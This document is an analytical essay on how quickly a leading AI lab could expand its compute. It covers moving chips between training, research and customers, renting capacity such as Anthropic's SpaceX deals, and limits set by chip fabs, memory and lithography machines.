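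Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites. The model attempts many tasks, and the lab adjusts it according to how well each attempt went. Chips at other sites can generate the attempts, since the sites only need to exchange text and an occasional updated copy of the model. But Patel says more attempts don't necessarily produce a better model. Chips also run further below their peak speed in this phase than in pretraining, as Denain and Wu assume in their cost estimates, so ten times as many chips may help less than that number suggests.

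Preparation takes time that extra chips cannot fully replace. Labs test a method at a small scale, then at a larger one, before they commit to the full run, and each test depends on the result of the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI ran into this limit with GPT-5. Its new methods for post-training, the training that follows pretraining, worked well on a smaller model, but using them on a model the size of GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments and more specially made training data. OpenAI was also under pressure from rivals to release something soon. The need to prepare comes close to ruling out a larger run when the deadline is a few months away, but a lab with a year or more can fit the preparation in, though it still takes time and resources. A lab in a great hurry could skip the tests and accept a higher risk that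 the run fails.

Taking compute away from experiments also slows research. As Tadepalli puts it, researchers without compute cannot find out which of their ideas work. He uses a model in which software progress depends on compute to the power 0.45, which gives a rough estimate of the loss. If a lab halved its compute for experiments during a two-month run, software progress would slow by 27%, and the lab would lose about half a month of progress. If it took away 90%, it would lose about 1.3 months. Experiments have diminishing returns, and the lab would presumably give up the least useful ones first.

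That loss looks small next to the ten or eleven months of progress that Whitfill and colleagues estimate a tenfold larger run would bring. Labs have nevertheless kept most of their R&D compute in research. One reason could be that they use experiments to make sure a big run works, which the comparison assumes. A simple formula is also a poor guide to the effects of a 90% cut, which might stop whole lines of research that the next model depends on.

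The chips that serve customers are the most expensive for a lab to reallocate. A lab that cut customers off would break contracts, and many customers would not come back when the run ended. At its revenue rate from the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would lose more than $11 billion in two months without customers. If inference takes 40% of its compute, the chips it freed would be worth about $2.7 billion over the same period, so it would give up more than $4 of revenue for every dollar's worth of compute.

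This price has risen steeply. Parekh reports that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. If inference had the same 40% share of compute in early 2025, taking a dollar's worth of chips from customers would have cost Anthropic only about a dollar of revenue then. Renting chips, if any are available, is now a better option for a lab than taking them from its customers. Patel says SpaceX has charged $25 million to $40 million per megawatt for ready-to-use compute, which is two or three times the usual price but still less than the $50 million Anthropic could earn from the same megawatt.

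A lab with enough savings could absorb the revenue it lost by reallocating compute. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to Parekh, enough to pay for compute at its third-quarter rate for about three years with no revenue. But its compute bill is growing, and investors might not accept the lost revenue. The hard limits on reallocation are chips that a lab does not control, such as those in some partners' clouds, and chips designed only for inference.

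### Longer runs

A lab can also put more compute into a training run by running it for longer on the same chips. Pretraining took about two months for Mythos and 3 to 5.5 months for GPT-4.5. If Anthropic had kept its 200 MW running for as long as OpenAI did, the run would have used 1.5 to 2.75 times as much compute without taking more chips from other work. But the same chips would have been tied up for longer, so Anthropic would have had to forgo more experiments.

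The gain is smaller when the lab has a deadline. To finish a longer run by the same date, it has to start earlier, when it has fewer chips. Suppose its fleet grows *G*-fold a year and it gives the run a fixed share of the chips it has on the first day. A run that lasts *T* years then gets compute in proportion to

$$T\,G^{-T}$$

For a given deadline, a training run gets the most compute when its length in years is *T* = 1/ln *G*, where *G* is the factor by which the fleet grows each year. If the fleet quadruples every year, the best length is a little under nine months. A run of that length would get about twice as much compute as a two-month run with the same deadline, although it lasts more than four times as long.

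Algorithmic progress shortens the best run length further, because a run that starts earlier has to use older methods. If, for illustration, methods improved enough each year to make the same compute three times as effective, the best length would be just under five months, and the gain over a two-month run would be only about a third. A lab can do somewhat better by adding chips partway through the run.

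Longer runs matter most when the deadline is further away. A lab that expected powerful AI within six months could not benefit in time from starting a nine-month run, but it could extend a run already under way if the result still seemed to be improving.

### Whether labs have used this room

In 2025, Epoch AI expected the growth of labs' total compute to slow, because larger investments take longer to turn into working chips. It thought training runs might still grow fivefold a year for another one or two years, since labs could give them a larger share of their compute.

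The largest run could not keep growing fivefold a year for much longer. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's total compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year, so the largest run's share of it would have to rise about 2.3-fold each year. If that share started at 10%, it would reach 23% after one year and 52% after two, and by the end of the third year the run would need more compute than OpenAI had.

Labs' total compute did not slow in this way. OpenAI's fleet, measured in H100e, more than quadrupled during 2025. At that rate, a training run could grow fivefold a year while its share of the fleet rose only slowly.

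The evidence on training runs suggests the opposite. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI. Until about September 2024, labs typically used a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New methods made post-training so effective that a lab could cut pretraining roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a lab that had needed to spend $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same result by spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, though Epoch AI was unsure how much that influenced OpenAI.

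OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute still rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so experiments probably took a growing share. Other labs were also slow to enlarge the training runs behind their best models. Epoch AI found that most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. The largest runs grew fivefold a year, but models such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth did not clearly beat smaller rivals.

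Patel's figure for Mythos is 200 MW. At the average efficiency of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025, that is about 170,000 H100e, or about 10 million H100e-days over two months. Epoch AI's ranges for GPT-4.5 imply between 3.6 million and 16.5 million H100e-days. The two runs were more than a year apart, so growth of fivefold a year would have made Mythos at least five times as large as GPT-4.5. This comparison is crude because it is between different labs, leaves out reinforcement learning and ignores any improvement in how well the chips were used.

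The largest run's share of a lab's fleet seems to have fallen as well. OpenAI probably had around 200,000 H100e in mid-2024, when it was training GPT-4.5, so that run used between a fifth and a half of them. The Mythos run used 10% to 14% of Anthropic's fleet. By moving its whole fleet to its largest run, a lab could have multiplied that run's compute by two to five in 2024, and by seven to ten at the start of 2026.

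Epoch AI expected the decline to end once labs worked out how to scale post-training, and thought that "GPT-6" would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Training runs could then grow unusually fast, because labs had kept adding chips in the meantime. A shortage of good training data or reinforcement learning tasks could prevent this, and adding chips would not by itself fix either shortage.

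The quantity is also becoming harder to define. If a lab uses a large model to write training data for a small one, a forecaster has to decide whether the large model's compute counts towards the small model's training run. Patel expects research and training to become even harder to distinguish as AI takes over more of the research and as models continue to learn after release.

### The split that *AI 2027* projected

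In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI takes over AI research during 2027. In the scenario's compute supplement, published in April 2025, Dean projected how a leading lab would divide its compute as this happened. He called this projection a best guess, in contrast to his better-informed forecasts of chip production. His categories are finer than Patel's, so the table below groups his artificial training data, experiments and AI research assistants as research.

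| Use | OpenAI's spending, 2024 | Patel's split, 2026 | *AI 2027* projection for 2026 | *AI 2027* projection for late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 7% | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| Research | 66% | 50% | 30% | 63% |
| Serving customers | 26% | 40% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring AI systems | not separate | not separate | 2% | 4% |

If Patel is right about current labs, the fall in training runs and rise in research that Dean projected had largely happened before 2027. Research already takes about the share that Dean expected for the second quarter of 2027, and training runs take less than he expected at any point. Part of the gap comes from definitions, because Dean counts all training runs, including those for models the lab never releases, while the figure for OpenAI's 2024 spending covers only the final runs of released models.

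Even so, his starting point was probably too high. He estimated that OpenAI had an average of 250,000 H100e in 2024 and that training runs used 40% of its compute that year. To support the 40% figure, he described a four-month pretraining run and two and a half months of reinforcement learning, each on 100,000 H100s, but together these would have used only about 22% of the year's compute.

Current labs differ most from Dean's projection in the share of compute that goes to customers. Dean expected this share to stay near 30%, then fall to 20% in early 2027 and 13% by the end of that year. He reasoned that a lab would delay releasing its best models because it could gain more by using them for its own research. Patel's figure of 40% is well above Dean's projection, although he also expects the share to fall and thinks labs had already begun to shift compute towards R&D in 2026.

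Dean projected that the share of compute used for experiments would grow the most, from 6% in 2026 to 35% in late 2027. He argued that once AI systems can do most of the research work, a lab has more ideas than it can test, and experiments become the bottleneck. He allocated only 6% of the fleet to running AI researchers, because more of them would have too little compute for their experiments.

A lab that followed this path would gain less from reallocation. By late 2027, training runs and research would use 83% of its fleet. If it stopped serving customers and kept its monitoring, its R&D compute would rise by only 16%, compared with 67% under Patel's split. Its training runs could still grow up to fivefold, but nearly all the extra chips would have to come from research.

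## How much a lab could rent or take over within a year

A lab that wants a bigger fleet quickly has to get chips that other firms own or use. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running, assuming chips take three months to install. Its fleet estimates imply that OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 18% of the running total, within its range of 15% to 20%, and that the five largest labs had 38%. If installation takes six months, 12 million were running, and the five labs had about half of them.

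The higher total leaves about 10 million H100e for other users. Some of this is Google and Meta compute that does not go to their AI labs. Epoch AI does not fully break down the rest, but its likely candidates are smaller developers of language models, companies that serve open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), and users of AI for images, video, biology and robotics. Little of this compute is in China, which gets less than a tenth of new AI data centre power, according to Dylan Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast.

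### Why so little of it is free

A cloud company usually has to borrow to build a data centre, and lenders want to see a customer first. As Patel describes it, the company gets a signed commitment from a customer and uses it to raise the money. By the time the chips are running, the customer has a claim on them for years. Anthropic, a typical customer, spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

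Nobody publishes the expiry dates of all these contracts, but a simple calculation shows how much their length matters. Suppose every chip goes out on a contract of *L* years when it starts running, and the world's stock of compute grows *G*-fold a year. The share of the stock that comes up for renewal in the next year is

$$G^{-(L-1)}-G^{-L}$$

The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. At that rate, two-thirds of it would come up for renewal within a year if all contracts lasted one year, 7% if they lasted three, and less than 1% if they lasted five. With three- or five-year contracts, the chips that came up would also be the oldest. Anthropic's contracts last from one to 20 years (Forlini 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

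Companies that run their own chips could offer them at any time, but they would give up whatever those chips earn, and some would be helping a competitor. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Forlini reports that it warns investors that all three could put their own compute needs first. Google does not seem to have much to spare, since it rented 110,000 chips from SpaceX in 2026. Buying a cloud company would probably not free many chips within a year, because its customers would normally keep their contracts.

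Some of the remaining compute is also spread across many small data centres, so it could serve a lab's customers but would be of little use for a large training run.

SpaceX and Meta are the main exceptions to the rule that companies find a customer before they build a data centre. Patel says both are rich enough to build without one. Once the chips are running, the companies can compare what they would earn by using them with what a lab would pay for them. A lab in a hurry will pay far more for working chips than for capacity in a data centre that will open in two years. Patel says SpaceX could recover its whole capital cost in a year at the prices it charged in 2026.

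### The Colossus deal

Anthropic's deal with SpaceX is the best evidence of how much compute a lab can rent at short notice. Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth in 2026. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told developers in May that revenue and usage had grown at an annualized rate of 80-fold in the first quarter. The company had too little compute to keep up. *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (Alderson, 2026) describes how Anthropic made usage at peak hours count more toward subscribers' limits.

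SpaceX, meanwhile, was struggling to use its Colossus 1 data centre and was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2 instead. Colossus 1 contained a mixture of H100, H200 and GB200 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's SpaceX has rented out access to its supercomputer's 220,000 Nvidia GPUs*. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into mismatched chips and delays in sending data when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other sites. These problems matter less for inference, because each copy of a model runs on a small group of chips that does not need to communicate with other sites.

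Anthropic announced on May 6 that it would rent all of Colossus 1, which gave it more than 300 MW and over 220,000 chips within the month. SpaceX disclosed the price two weeks later in its stock-market filing, quoted in Willison (2026). Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June while SpaceX handed over the capacity. The total is nearly $45 billion (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026).

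The deal also covered part of Colossus 2. SpaceX's June prospectus put the total at about 325,000 chips, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). That is nearly as many as SpaceX was running at the two sites at the end of 2025. If the mix of chips was similar, the total comes to a little over 500,000 H100e, which means that in about two months Anthropic rented the equivalent of about 45% of its own fleet at the end of 2025.

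Comparing the price with other deals requires converting it to dollars per megawatt. The 105,000 chips outside Colossus 1 probably drew about 200 MW, assuming they used the same power per chip as the Memphis campus average. *Musk and Colossus* (Heffernan, 2026), citing Epoch AI, puts the whole campus at 1.29 GW for 670,000 chips. On that estimate, Anthropic was paying $15 billion a year for about 500 MW in total, or $30 million per megawatt, which is two to three times the usual $10 million to $15 million. The price was about $3.20 per H100e-hour, compared with the $1.95 that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic paid in 2024.

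Google rented from SpaceX shortly afterwards at about $4.50 per H100e-hour, 40% more than Anthropic paid. Patel puts Google's price at $40 million per megawatt.

Anthropic kept renting more compute from SpaceX. 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026) reports that Anthropic's maximum commitment had reached $84.5 billion by the end of September, according to documents seen by Reuters. In October the maximum was $120.5 billion, and Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered everything, probably in December. That is $37 billion a year, almost as much as Anthropic's entire compute bill at its third-quarter rate. At the $25 million to $40 million per megawatt a year that SpaceX has charged, $37 billion would rent 0.9 to 1.5 GW.

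Either company can cancel these agreements on 90 days' notice. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote that SpaceX asked for the short term, and SpaceX told regulators that it could easily rent the capacity to someone else if Anthropic left. Cape Fear Advisors report that neither side can give notice before January 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on the other. When Anthropic disclosed these terms in October, it could therefore count on keeping the chips for only five to seven more months. That is long enough for most training runs, but a lab that needed the chips for two years would risk losing them.

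### What expensive compute did to Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, about half of its compute bill. It told investors that this compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts. If the short-term price was two to three times the usual price, Anthropic paid half its bill for only a quarter to a third of its compute, and the premium was $2.5 billion to $3.3 billion.

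Anthropic does not name the supplier. SpaceX's largest customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, also paid SpaceX about $5.0 billion that quarter, so most of the short-term compute probably came from SpaceX.

Anthropic spent 58 cents on compute for each dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents in the second quarter, according to Cape Fear Advisors. It made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. Nolan reports that Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on the short-term compute, but also on $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. Excluding those charges and stock-based pay, it still made a profit, though its margin fell from 19% to 15%.

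Revenue rose by $5.4 billion from the second quarter to the third, while the compute bill rose by $4.3 billion. Each extra dollar of compute came with about $1.25 of extra revenue, down from about $3 in the previous quarter. Price was only one reason for the fall. Patel thinks labs were also moving compute from customers to R&D, and price cuts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth.

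Even so, renting at these prices can be profitable if the chips serve customers, because Anthropic can earn up to $50 million a year from each megawatt. Compute for research brings in no revenue at first, so the lab has to pay for it from profits or investors' money. Anthropic had $146.6 billion to draw on at the end of September, including a credit line.

### A short-run supply curve

A supply curve shows how much of something sellers will provide at each price. The 2026 deals give a few points on the curve for compute that a lab can get within a year.

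| Deal | Rent ($ million per MW a year) | Amount | Time to delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's expansion for Anthropic, signed in April | Probably near the usual 10–15 | 1 GW planned for 2026 | Up to eight months |
| Anthropic's first agreements with SpaceX | About 30 | 0.5 GW | One to two months |
| Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX as of October | 25–40 | 0.9–1.5 GW, including the first 0.5 GW | About seven months from the first deal |

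New contracts usually take years to deliver, but the Amazon deal that Epoch AI describes is an exception. Amazon was already Anthropic's main supplier and makes its own chips, so it could probably draw on capacity it had already planned. A new customer might not have got the same terms.

Anthropic roughly doubled the capacity it could add in eight months, from about 1 GW to between 1.9 and 2.5 GW, by paying two to three times the usual price. It also got the first half a gigawatt much sooner. Without the short-term rental from SpaceX, a fleet on course for 5 GW at the end of 2026 would have reached only 3.5 to 4.1 GW, so the rental made the fleet 1.2 to 1.4 times as large.

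These points overstate how much supply depends on price, because SpaceX was installing new chips throughout the year. Much of the compute it promised in October did not exist in May, so Anthropic could not have rented it then at any price. A curve for a two-month deadline would be steeper. By the end of 2026, another deal as large as the first SpaceX deal would add only 10% to a fleet of 5 GW.

Higher prices free some existing chips. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that SpaceX now gets more than half its revenue from renting out AI compute, and that Musk has put aside internal projects such as the image generator Grok Imagine. A company that rents chips on a long contract at $13 million per megawatt could also make a large profit by subletting them at $40 million, if its contract allows. But Patel points out that anyone can earn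 more than $10 million to $15 million per megawatt by downloading an open-weight model and selling access to it. A lab has to offer more than that to get the chips.

Rented chips can increase a lab's R&D compute even if they are suitable only for serving customers. Suppose a lab has 5 GW and uses 3 GW for R&D and 2 GW for inference. If it rents 1 GW and moves half its customers there, it can use 4 GW for R&D, a third more, without dropping any customers. That 1 GW gain is half of what it would get by dropping them all.

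### When rivals want the same chips

Anthropic was competing with other bidders, and the number of chips ready for use changes little in a few months. As a hypothetical example, suppose 1 GW is available for rent, companies outside the frontier labs would pay up to $20 million per megawatt per year, and one lab could earn $50 million a year from each megawatt. If no other lab bids, it gets the whole gigawatt for a little over $20 billion a year. If a second lab could earn as much, the two would bid the price up towards $50 million. Each might then get half a gigawatt for nearly $25 billion a year, which is more than the first lab would have paid for the whole gigawatt if it were the only lab bidding.

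SpaceX has easily found other customers. The start-up Reflection AI agreed to pay it $150 million a month, according to *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026). An unnamed customer signed up to pay $1.11 billion a month from December 1, according to *SpaceX landed its fourth billion-dollar AI customer* (The News International, 2026).

If a result convinced one lab's leaders that powerful AI was coming soon, it would probably convince their rivals too, and they would all compete for more chips in the same month. A forecaster should therefore assume that several labs are bidding, unless only one of them knows about the result. If three labs split the extra 0.9 to 1.5 GW equally, each would get 0.3 to 0.5 GW, which would expand a 5 GW fleet by 6% to 10%.

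Each lab would probably pay the high price for only a small part of its fleet. Patel expects most compute to rent for less than $20 million per megawatt even at the end of 2027, because most builders will still need a customer before they can borrow.

### The pool shrinks as the leaders grow

The compute a lab could take from others gets smaller, relative to its own fleet, as its share of the world's total rises. In Epoch AI's illustration of two labs that start with 20% of the world's compute, their fleets quadruple every year while the world's stock triples. After *t* years their share is

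$$s(t)=20\%\times\left(\frac{4}{3}\right)^t$$

The share doubles when (4/3)*ᵗ* = 2, which takes 2.4 years.

Patel comes to a similar result from the other direction, by estimating how much of the world's new compute OpenAI and Anthropic will get. He puts their share of new capacity at about 30% in 2026 and 40% to 50% in 2027, based on contracts already signed. If the world's stock grows *G*-fold in a year and the two labs get a fraction *m* of what is added, their share of the total goes from *s* to

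$$s'=\frac{s}{G}+m\left(1-\frac{1}{G}\right)$$

With the stock tripling each year and both calculations starting from 20% at the end of 2025, the results are close:

| End of year | Epoch AI's illustration | Patel's shares of new compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20% | 20% |
| 2026 | 27% | 27% |
| 2027 | 36% | 36–42% |

This agreement is partly luck. Epoch AI calls its illustration naive, and Patel gives shares of electrical power, which may differ from shares of H100e. His numbers are also round. A 30% share of the 30 GW he expects the world to add in 2026 would take the two labs above 6 GW each, but elsewhere he says only that both will pass 5 GW.

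The effect on headroom follows from a formula like the one for reallocation. If a lab has a share *s* of the world's compute and can rent a fraction *φ* of everyone else's, its headroom is

$$H=1+\frac{\varphi(1-s)}{s}$$

Anthropic had about 7% of the world's running compute at the end of 2025. The chips it rented from SpaceX in May and June equaled 3.6% of everyone else's compute. The table shows how much renting the same fraction would add to the compute of a lab with a larger share. If the two leading labs are about equal in size, each would have around 13% of the world's running compute at the end of 2026 and 20% a year later.

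| Lab's share of world compute | Headroom from renting 3.6% of the rest | Headroom from renting 10% of the rest | Fraction of the rest needed to double the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 1.45 | 2.25 | 8% |
| 13% | 1.24 | 1.67 | 15% |
| 20% | 1.14 | 1.40 | 25% |
| 40% | 1.05 | 1.15 | 67% |

The pool is still growing in absolute terms. If the world's stock of compute tripled in both 2026 and 2027, and the two labs' share of it doubled over that period, the compute outside those labs would grow more than sixfold.

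The two leaders could also stop gaining share. They can outbid everyone else only because they earn more per megawatt, and Patel thinks this advantage would shrink if safety concerns or regulation kept them from releasing their best models. He doubts they could take 70% to 80% of new compute in 2028 at close to current prices. They might have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt, and Google, Meta and Amazon might still refuse to sell them that much compute.

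The fraction a lab can rent quickly, *φ*, could also rise. SpaceX plans to build about 13 GW in 2027, according to *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026), which identifies sites for more than 9 GW of it. The full 13 GW would be about a quarter of what Patel expects the world to add that year (50 GW). If SpaceX keeps offering short contracts, labs could rent much more compute within a few months than they could in 2026. Patel expects Anthropic and OpenAI to rent a good deal of SpaceX's compute anyway, so his forecast of their growth already includes part of it.

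Early signs suggest that chips are becoming easier to rent. In November 2026 SpaceX cut its rent for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12, roughly what its largest customers pay, according to a SemiAnalysis report described in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026). Small customers had been paying extra because chips were scarce. In an index of actual deals, rents for three types of Nvidia chip were 9% to 24% below their autumn peaks. New US curbs on Chinese companies' remote use of Nvidia chips may free more capacity, as Parekh notes.

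Prices are still high compared with those in long contracts. In late November a B200, a Blackwell chip similar to the GB200, rented for $9.07 an hour. If it draws as much power as a GB200, that is about $38 million per megawatt per year, or roughly three times the usual price.

Anthropic has also decided not to renew its rental of about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX is offering them for early 2027 at around $5 per GPU-hour, 23% below the market price. Another lab could rent them within months, but they draw about 70 MW, so they would add less than 2% to a fleet of 5 GW.

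## How much could be built in one to five years

Renting only moves chips from one user to another, so increasing the world's total compute requires making more chips, building data centers for them and supplying power. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated the lead time for each step, meaning the time from deciding to get more compute to first using it.

| What has to happen | Lab's investment in compute | Lead time |
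|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | About 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The middle column shows how much compute the lab wants, not the price of the building or factory. A lab that wants $300 billion of compute may need tens of millions of chips. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Nvidia, Google and Amazon, produced only one to two million H100s in 2024, so an order that large would require new factories.

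Between $30 million and $300 billion there are four factors of ten, and the lead time grows from nothing to four or five years. Epoch AI's rule is that each tenfold increase adds about a year. For an investment *I*, the lead time in years is roughly

$$L\approx\log_{10}\frac{I}{\$30\text{ million}}$$

Longer lead times slow growth because investors prefer to see the returns on one step before paying for the next. OpenAI's compute was then worth over $15 billion and, at its growth rate at the time, would have reached $1 trillion by about 2030. Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this until about 2035, but acknowledged that the effect might be only half as large.

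### How the rule has held up

The best-known exception is Colossus, which xAI built in 122 days for more than 100,000 H100s. xAI already had a building, an idle appliance factory, according to Dylan Patel in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a podcast interview from March 2026. He also says Amazon has built data centres in as little as eight months. Meta, by contrast, expects its Hyperion site of more than 1.5 GW to take four to five years. But large sites usually open one building at a time, so a lab can start using the first chips long before the last building is finished.

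Renting now takes longer than the table implies. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) reports that SemiAnalysis asked every small cloud company it knew for a small cluster, and all of them were fully booked.

The rule is least accurate for the compute labs added in 2026. OpenAI was on course to add more than 3 GW that year. At Patel's estimate of roughly $50 billion per gigawatt, that would cost at least $150 billion. The rule gives a lead time of 3.7 years for that much compute. OpenAI would therefore have had to commit to it around late 2022, when it released ChatGPT, but it signed its biggest deals in 2025.

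OpenAI could grow this fast because it took a larger share of existing factories' output, and those factories were shifting from chips for phones and PCs to chips for AI. A lab that can grow this way doesn't need new factories. But most of that shift has already happened, according to Patel. Nvidia is now the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix, the biggest maker of memory for AI chips. The rule probably describes the world's total compute better than any one lab's, and the two largest labs are now big enough for the world total to limit them.

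### Wafers and memory

Chips are made on silicon discs called wafers, in factories called fabs. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin chips, Nvidia's newest generation, takes about 55,000 wafers from TSMC's 3-nanometre process, 6,000 from its older 5-nanometre process and 170,000 wafers of memory.

The 3-nanometre wafers are in short supply because every major family of AI chips is moving to that process at about the same time. Chiam and colleagues expected AI to take just under 60% of them in 2026 and 86% in 2027. TSMC cannot simply install more machines, because it has run out of cleanroom, the dust-free space where they have to stand. It was slow to expand. Its capital spending did not pass its earlier peak until 2025, more than two years after the AI boom began. In July 2026, according to S&P Global (2026), it raised its capital spending plan for the year to between $60 billion and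 $64 billion, above the $53.6 billion analysts had expected.

Most of that money will produce chips later. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* reports that new 3-nanometre fabs will start volume production in Taiwan in the first half of 2027, in Arizona in the second half, and in Japan in 2028. TweakTown's *TSMC can't keep up with AI chip demand* cites TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, as saying that a new plant takes two to three years to build and that increasing its output takes another year or two. A fab that TSMC decided on in December 2026 would therefore reach full output between late 2029 and late 2031.

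Until then, a buyer with more money can get more wafers mainly by taking them from other buyers. Smartphones were due to use 437,000 of the 3-nanometre wafers in 2026. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a quarter of those wafers would make about 700,000 Rubin chips or 1.5 million of Google's TPUv7s. By Patel's ratio, that is about 2 GW. This would add 7% to the 30 GW that he expects the world to install in 2026, but a single lab that got all of it could expand a 5 GW fleet by 40%. Much less will be left to take in 2027, when phones and all other non-AI products together get 14% of 3-nanometre wafers.

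The extra chips would also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory, and nearly four times in its newest version. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building fabs, so Patel expects no significant new fabs before late 2027 or 2028.

For now, more HBM means less memory for consumer devices. If shipments of these devices fell by 25%, the freed memory would equal nearly 80% of 2026's HBM demand in bits, according to Chiam and colleagues. But because HBM takes much more wafer area per bit, the same wafers would yield only about 20% to 27% more HBM. Buyers would probably also have to pay more, since memory makers' margins on ordinary memory had caught up with those on HBM.

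Sources disagree somewhat about packaging, the step that joins processor and memory. TweakTown describes it as a tighter limit than wafers, while Chiam and colleagues think it is easing. Packaging is simpler than making wafers, and TSMC can pass some of it to other firms, so money should help more with packaging than with fabs.

### Lithography machines

The most advanced wafers, for processors and memory alike, need machines that print patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin chips takes about two million exposures, each covering a whole wafer. One machine exposes about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so making a gigawatt of chips each year takes

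$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000}{75\times 0.9\times 8760}\approx 3.4\text{ machines}$$

Patel rounds this to 3.5. At $300 million to $400 million each, the machines cost about $1.2 billion, compared with $50 billion for the finished gigawatt.

In March, Patel expected ASML's output to rise from about 70 EUV machines in 2026 to a little over 100 by 2030. ASML has since raised its plans. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* puts its capacity at 65 machines a year now, 85 in 2027 and 110 in 2028, so it would pass Patel's 2030 figure two years early.

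This has a limited effect on chip production because fabs keep using their old machines. They already had 250 to 300. Patel's forecast implied about 700 by the end of 2030, enough for 200 GW of chips a year if every machine made AI chips. If ASML's output stays at 110 a year after 2028, there will be about 750, enough for roughly 215 GW.

EUV machines are probably not the main limit yet. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, making 30 GW of chips a year takes about 105 machines, well under half of those installed. Patel expects them to become the main limit by 2028 or 2029, once there are enough cleanrooms. According to Euronext's *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears*, nearly all of ASML's expanded EUV capacity through 2027 is already booked. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reports that in October ASML said its planned supply for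 2027 and 2028 would still fall short of demand and that it was looking for ways to add more, mainly from 2028.

### Why suppliers respond slowly

Suppliers are expanding surprisingly slowly given what the chips can earn. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in August, the host, Dwarkesh Patel (no relation to Dylan), estimated that $6 billion spent on fabs and their equipment adds enough capacity to make a gigawatt of chips every year. Over five years, the first year's chips run for five years, the second year's for four and so on, which adds up to 15 gigawatt-years. The chips would bring in $750 billion if each gigawatt earned $50 billion a year, the most that Anthropic has earned. The host assumed $100 billion per gigawatt a year and got well over $1 trillion. Much of this revenue has to pay for the chips, the data centres, the power and the labs' research, but even a small part would repay the $6 billion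 many times over.

Dylan Patel argues that demand takes years to reach the far end of the supply chain. Nvidia orders somewhat less than the labs want, and some of its suppliers plan for only half as much, because they have lived through earlier booms and busts and doubt that this boom will last. In early 2026, Carl Zeiss, which makes the mirrors for ASML's machines, did not expect to need enough mirrors for 100 machines a year.

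Memory shows how long this can take. By Patel's account, it was clear in 2024 that new AI models would need far more memory, but prices took about a year to reflect this. Manufacturers took another three to six months to start building fabs, which take two years to build, so more than a third of the delay came before construction started.

Money can shorten the time before a supplier decides to expand. A lab or chip company can sign long contracts, pay deposits or finance the expansion. Patel suggests that someone could offer ASML $1 billion for the right to buy ten machines two years later, though he doubts that ASML would agree. Money helps less once a supplier has decided to expand. Zeiss makes the mirrors for EUV machines, about 18 for each, almost by hand and to tolerances so fine that a small defect can ruin them. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people there do this work, and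 training more takes time. ASML also has more than ten thousand direct and indirect suppliers, and a shortage at any of them could delay the machines.

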